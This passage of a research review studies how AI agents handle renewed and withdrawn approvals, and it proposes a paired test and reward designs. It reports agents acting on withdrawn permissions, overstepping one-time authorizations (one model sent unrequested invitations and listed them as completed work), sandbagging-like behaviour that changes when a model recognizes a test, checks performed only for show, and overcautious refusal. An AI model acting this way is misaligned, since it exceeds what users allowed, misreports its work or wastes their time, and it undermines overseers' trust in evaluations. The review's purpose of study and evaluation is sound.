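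The service has to check each approval together with the premise it was based on. Suppose a reviewer approves a change to version 7 of a document. After the document moves to version 8, someone approves the change again and then withdraws that second approval. A system that checks separately for an approval that hasn't been withdrawn and a record naming the current version might find both and treat the change as approved, even though the only remaining approval is for version 7. A renewal system could make the same mistake by combining the manager's old permission with a new security check that IT carried out for a different request.

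Standard tests of agents can miss when an agent acts on a withdrawn permission. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles customer requests such as returning an order, and added a permission that the customer could withdraw. When the permission was withdrawn just before the agent was due to change the database, four of the five models made the change in every run, and the test's official scorer gave them full credit. The agents weren't to blame, since they had no way to learn of the withdrawal. But the scorer checks only whether the database ends up in the expected state, so it can't tell an authorized change from an unauthorized one. A developer who trained or chose agents by that score alone would have no reason to prefer one that respects a withdrawal.

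### Carrying on after the task

Agents sometimes extend their authority beyond the single occasion a user approved. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and some tempting ways to overstep. One of these was to save information or schedule follow-ups when the user had asked for something only once. Qwen3.6-35B did this most often, in 15.7% of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 15.3%. Llama 4 Maverick did it in only 0.3%, but that may just be because it did less overall, since it completed only 27% of the tasks.

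In one task, a user wants to use an online poll to find a time for a quarterly meeting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the poll correctly, but it also sent calendar invitations and saved a summary, apparently because the poll software's output showed these steps as still open. It then listed them among its completed work, as if the user had wanted them. An agent that schedules a follow-up in this way gives itself a standing instruction without anyone deciding when it should end.

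These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues built the tasks to tempt the models. A person also examined 20 of the tasks and found a defect in the permitted route in six. But for 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without any overstepping, so most of the overstepping was avoidable. Each task took place in a single session, so the study didn't test whether an agent would still be using a one-time permission a month later.

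### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a renewal with a first grant on the same facts, so they show that agents often miss changes, but not that an earlier approval makes them do so. An assistant that overlooks the designer's departure when it renews the design program might overlook it just as easily if asked to buy the program for the first time. The fault would then lie in how the assistant gathers and uses information, and treating renewals more strictly would address only part of it.

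The nearest comparison is *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026), which tested how AI models that approve or deny requests respond to claims they cannot verify. In six of seven settings, the reviewers approved more often when the claim came in a separate follow-up message than when it was part of the original request. The history of a request can therefore affect the decision even when the facts are identical. But any earlier decision by the reviewer in that study was a denial, so the effect of an earlier approval is still unmeasured.

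## How could agents be trained and tested to renew well?

Testing whether an earlier approval makes an agent less careful requires giving the agent the same decision twice, once with the approval on record and once without. The design below is a proposal for doing that.

### A proposed test

The test has 120 base cases, 30 each about prescriptions, data access, payments and standing instructions. Each case has two versions, a first request and a renewal. For the design program, the manager asks the assistant either to start or to renew a $40-a-month subscription. The team, the inbox, the staff directory and the price are the same in both versions. The renewal adds only a record that she approved the program in April.

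The two versions must also match in less obvious ways. Both need a click, because if the renewal went through by itself and only the first request needed one, omission bias could produce a difference unrelated to the old approval. The team also has no saved designs to lose, because stopping must be no more disruptive than never starting.

Each case then has no change in its facts since April, an irrelevant change or a material one. The designer might have moved to another desk, which is irrelevant, or left the company, which is material. The agent can learn of a change in three ways:

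- *Announced:* the request mentions it.
- *Discoverable:* the staff directory shows it, if the agent looks.
- *Implied:* the inbox contains an invitation to the designer's farewell lunch.

A case without a change needs only one version, so each base case has 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 versions, and the whole test has 1,680. The agent sees each version in a separate session so that it can't compare them.

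The 360 pairs with a material change should be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. If an agent decides differently in a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, or 4.1 if the three pairs from each base case always have the same result.

Deciding which changes are material takes some care. In describing *Matoi*, a system for reusing the analysis behind an approval, Wang (2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds $73 and notifies an internal help desk. A new dashboard theme isn't material, but a change to a notification address outside the company is. If the refund falls to $50, the agent has to redo part of the analysis, but the action may still be within what the owner allowed. The test needs cases like this among its irrelevant changes, because otherwise an agent that refuses whenever anything related changes would get a perfect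 score.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has a good way to weed out bad test cases: it kept a task only if a model that knew the crucial fact usually got the task right and a model that didn't usually got it wrong. For renewals, the screening model shouldn't be one of the models being tested. It should also see both versions of each case, because screening on only one could create or hide a gap between them.

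### What to measure

- *Approval gap:* the approval rate for renewals minus the rate for first requests, calculated separately for each kind of change.
- *Catch rate:* the share of material changes after which the agent refuses, or asks about the changed fact before acting.
- *False alarm rate:* the share of cases without a material change in which the agent refuses or asks the user to decide again. A quick lookup that doesn't bother anyone isn't a false alarm, but the test should record what it costs.
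- *Questions per case:* how often the agent interrupts the user. Too many requests lead people to give broad, lasting approvals, as Surapani and colleagues warn.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these. Suppose an agent handles 500 first requests and 500 renewals, and 50 of each rely on a fact that is no longer true.

| | Sound requests approved | Outdated requests approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
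| First requests | 441 of 450 | 5 of 50 | 97.2% |
| Renewals | 450 of 450 | 35 of 50 | 93.0% |
| All | 891 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 95.1% |

The agent's accuracy is 95.1%, but approving everything would score 90%. The approval gap is only 7.8 points over all requests but 60 points for the outdated ones. The agent's approval of a first request has a strength of 9.8 as evidence, about the same as the careful reviewer's in the earlier example, while its approval of a renewal has a strength of only 1.4. Its accuracy would be higher if outdated renewals were rarer. If they made up 2% of renewals, the agent would be 98.6% accurate on renewals and would still approve 70% of the outdated ones.

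### When some gap is justified

An agent can approve more renewals than first requests without being biased. If IT never recorded the results of its security check on the mailbox access, the old approval is the only evidence of what it found. Suppose that approval raises the probability that the access is appropriate from 60% to 93%, as the careful reviewer's did. An agent that needs to be 80% sure should then approve the renewal but not the first request, even though the other facts it can see are the same.

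To control for this, the test can give the first request the same evidence without the approval. Both files would contain a note from IT saying, "We checked this assistant in April and found no security problems." Only the renewal file would show that the manager gave access. Since both files contain everything the reviewer learned, the gap should disappear.

Another version of the renewal would state that software extended the permission automatically, without review. Such an extension isn't evidence for renewing, so any gap it produces is status quo bias. A sensible agent would show its largest gap when a careful reviewer left no notes, and no gap after an automatic extension. It should also show almost no gap after a material change, because a check in April can't have covered a tool that the assistant gained in September.

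### What the reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An agent scored only on completed tasks does best by completing all of them, including those whose approval has ended. *StateForge* (2026), a training method unrelated to the list-keeping system of the same name, scores agents by whether they produce the right changes to a database, and acknowledges that passing this check doesn't establish that an action is authorized. If the only scoring rule is a penalty for unauthorized actions, the agent does best by refusing everything.

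A better score counts both. Let $q$ be the probability that an approval is out of date. Give the agent 1 point for completing a task with a valid approval, subtract $H$ for acting on an invalid one, subtract $c$ for a question to the user, and give 0 for stopping. Going ahead is worth $(1-q) - qH$ on average. Asking first, and then doing what the user says, is worth $(1-q) - c$. So asking is better than going ahead when

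$$c < qH,$$

which is the same rule as for a check before an irreversible action. Counting only completion sets $H$ to zero, so asking never pays. Counting only caution removes the point for completing a valid task, so the agent can never do better than stop.

If nearly all the renewals in training are sound, an agent could learn to treat the word "renewal" as a cue to approve, even with a balanced score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found a similar shortcut. They trained agents on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems, and attached an irrelevant label to all the factual questions. When the label looked like a reference to a web index, agents learned to treat it as a cue to search the web. Adding it to grade-school math problems raised their search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed, because an agent could ignore what it found and still solve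 the problem.

Yang and colleagues removed the effect by having another model judge each tool call and subtracting half a point for each unnecessary one. That penalty alone would be wrong for renewals, because an agent could avoid it by never checking anything. The score would also have to penalize skipping a necessary check.

Paired examples would more directly discourage the shortcut of approving every renewal. The trainer shows the agent two renewals that differ in one fact, such as whether the designer still works there, and gives credit only if both decisions are right. An agent that approves every renewal then gets no credit, whereas it would get half if the trainer graded each decision separately. Other pairs would present the same facts once as a renewal and once as a new request. Half of the renewals in the first kind of pair are outdated, far more than in real life, so the trainer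 should mix in plenty of ordinary renewals to keep the agent from becoming too suspicious.

### Learning when to ask, and about what

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small model to ask about ambiguous questions on financial tables, such as a question that gives no year when the table covers two. The model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question. It lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one, or for asking about a clear question, and got nothing for leaving a clear question alone. It also earned a reward for each question according to how much the user's reply helped:

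$$\log P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{reply}) - \log P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{no reply}).$$

A fixed model calculates both probabilities, so the reward doesn't drift as the agent learns.

After training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. An untrained model prompted to decide for itself whether to ask did so more often on clear questions (41.0%) than on ambiguous ones (32.9%). Fine-tuning on example conversations improved the answers, but the resulting model never asked for clarification.

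An agent that asks questions in 26% of clear cases would still ask far too often when handling renewals. If 5% of renewals had a material change, an agent with these rates would catch most of them, but about 85% of its questions would be needless. Larger penalties for needless questions would help, as would letting the agent look things up before it asks. The simulated user also knew the right answer to every question, but a busy manager may not.

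The same kind of reward could teach an agent to check the right premise. An agent deciding whether to renew the design program should be rewarded for looking up the designer in the staff directory but not for looking up the office address, because only the first helps with the decision. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly values questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

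A trainer could also require the agent to name the fact it relied on, for example "Renewed because the directory still lists a designer," so that the manager could easily spot a wrong premise. But the trainer should reward an explanation only when the right decision follows from it. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents wrote down what they believed before each action. Agents rewarded only for that statement scored between 15% and 25% on three benchmarks, while agents trained on the same number of examples with a reward for their actions scored between 24% and 56%.

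### Keeping the reasons with the approval

Besides training the model, developers can use the software around it to store some of what it would otherwise have to remember. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for agents that write software, records each human approval in a receipt that lists the approver, the action, its target and scope, and the version of the code. As with the queued trading order, a new version of the code voids the old approval.

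That works because a version number covers everything in the code. The manager's team has no version number, so her receipt would need another field stating the premise and where to check it: "We have a designer; see the staff directory."

Storing the evidence behind an approval saves little computing. In Wang's comparison, rechecking only what had changed instead of everything saved 3.49% in one programming language and 1.79% in another. The better reason to store a premise is so the agent knows what to look for.

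An agent can most easily learn the reason for an approval when the manager first gives it, but agents rarely ask for information they will need only later. Wu and colleagues gave eight models everyday tasks for imaginary users with unspoken preferences, then later tasks that depended on those preferences while the user was offline. Telling a model the relevant preference raised its success rate by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points. Prompting it to ask about such preferences in advance recovered at most 15.5% of that gain. It would therefore be safer for the software to request a reason with every lasting approval than to rely on the agent to ask.

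### Marking what depends on a change

In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) link an agent's memories in a network that records which ones depend on which. If the agent learned that the designer had left, PACMI, like CUPMem, would treat the memory that the team needs the design program as doubtful, but it would find that memory by following the recorded links. It would keep the April approval only as history.

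PACMI never deletes the old text, which matters for renewals because the assistant still needs the date of the last real review. In the same study, a system that let a model rewrite memories in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past.

PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best rival system, and the whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. The most important part was a separate step that checks each question for such assumptions, without which accuracy fell to 83%. When PACMI didn't follow the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had just six old memories, so the answering model usually received the new information anyway.

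The researchers also supplied the links. The hard part for a real assistant would be working out that the program depended on the designer. A premise stored with the approval would provide that link.

Leaving the old fact next to the new one is risky. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements, including the current answer to a question, and told them that newer statements replaced older ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated answer still lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Many of the "new" facts contradicted common knowledge, such as who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the effect may be smaller for facts about an office.

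### Prompting a check at the moment of action

Phukan and colleagues suspect that telling an agent to verify the facts it relies on would help, but they didn't test it. They also point out that the agent would first have to list assumptions that the request doesn't state. Stored premises would make that list much shorter.

How firmly the software intervenes also makes a large difference. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), agents carried out long projects in which the user canceled some steps and mentioned finished ones again. The table gives the share of projects that Qwen3-235B completed without a mistake when it didn't reason before each turn.

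| What the agent gets | Flawless projects |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, and software that blocks violations | 98% |

In one project, an agent repeated a step that the checklist showed as done. Likewise, showing an agent "approval ended in October" may not stop it from relying on that approval.

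Blocking works only if the software has accurate information about the current situation. On PM-Bench, the simulated week of deferred tasks, the software had to determine from ordinary text whether a task was due, and it made enough mistakes that blocking made one model do worse than with no help. Software should therefore enforce end dates and spending limits, which it can read from a record, and leave the decision about whether an authorization is still needed to an agent that can ask.

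Agents can also check too often. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated everyday apps, with some memories out of date. Agents that checked every time had fewer harmful outcomes than agents that never checked (8.5% versus 19.5%), but they also completed fewer tasks (11% versus 35.5%).

AMV-Guard checks a memory only if the result could change what the agent does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a stored address is out of date, a lookup is right 90% of the time, and holding the package costs $5. If the lookup supports the address, the chance that the address is out of date falls to 1.2%. If the lookup contradicts it, the chance rises to 50%. If the package is worth less than $10, the agent should send it whatever the lookup shows, so there is no reason to check. If it is worth more than about $410, the agent should hold it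 whatever the lookup shows, so it should skip the lookup and ask the user or find a better source. The lookup can be worthwhile only for packages between those two values.

In a second simulated environment, AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that chose all its checks in advance. Neither version let a harmful action through because of an outdated memory. But with the apps, AMV-Guard completed only 28% of tasks, so caution can still keep an agent from completing tasks even when it avoids needless checks.

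### Tracking what the agent still has to do

An agent needs a record of whether each standing instruction is still pending. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRO-MEMORY, a system that keeps each intention together with the messages that support it, including later changes. It removes an intention once the agent has acted on it or the user has withdrawn it. In one example, after a user canceled a call to an insurance desk, PRO-MEMORY dropped the call, while a rival system later proposed it anyway.

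On PM-Bench, PRO-MEMORY raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score from 0.52 to 0.76 and cut its needless actions from 22.5 to 10 per 100 steps. Removing the links to supporting messages more than doubled needless actions by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models also got feedback from the test's scorer after each simulated day, which few assistants would get at work.

### Agents that game the test

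An agent might behave carefully only because it recognizes a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model can recognize a test without acting differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognition and behavior change can diverge substantially. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models changed their compliance rate by more than one percentage point.

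An agent that suspects it is in a renewal test may become careful with every request, which would shrink the approval gap to nothing. Testers should hide each renewal among ordinary tasks and build cases from real records where people have consented. They should also compare the results with an audit of renewals the agent has handled in normal use. If the agent questions 20% of renewals in the test and 2% in normal use, and material changes are about equally common in both, the test result is weak evidence of how it normally handles renewals.

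An agent can also learn to perform checks only for show. For example, it might open the staff directory, ignore what it finds and renew the program. Testers can detect this by rerunning the case from the lookup onward with the opposite result. If the agent's decision never depends on whether the directory lists the designer, the lookup was only for show. *Project Ariadne* (2026) runs a similar test on an agent's reasoning, replacing one step with a contrary one and rerunning the rest.

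Testers should change the result of a check in both directions, because *Breaking the Chain* (2026) found that models' responses to an edited intermediate result depend on the direction of the edit. If an agent stops when the designer disappears from the directory but doesn't go ahead when the designer reappears, it is using the check only as an excuse to refuse.

The result must also come from a record that the agent can't write. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a rule against logging a customer's consent without obtaining it. Software could easily confirm that the consent field reads "true", but the agent fills in that field, so the check can't show whether the customer consented. A note in the assistant's own memory that reads "premise confirmed" is no more reliable.
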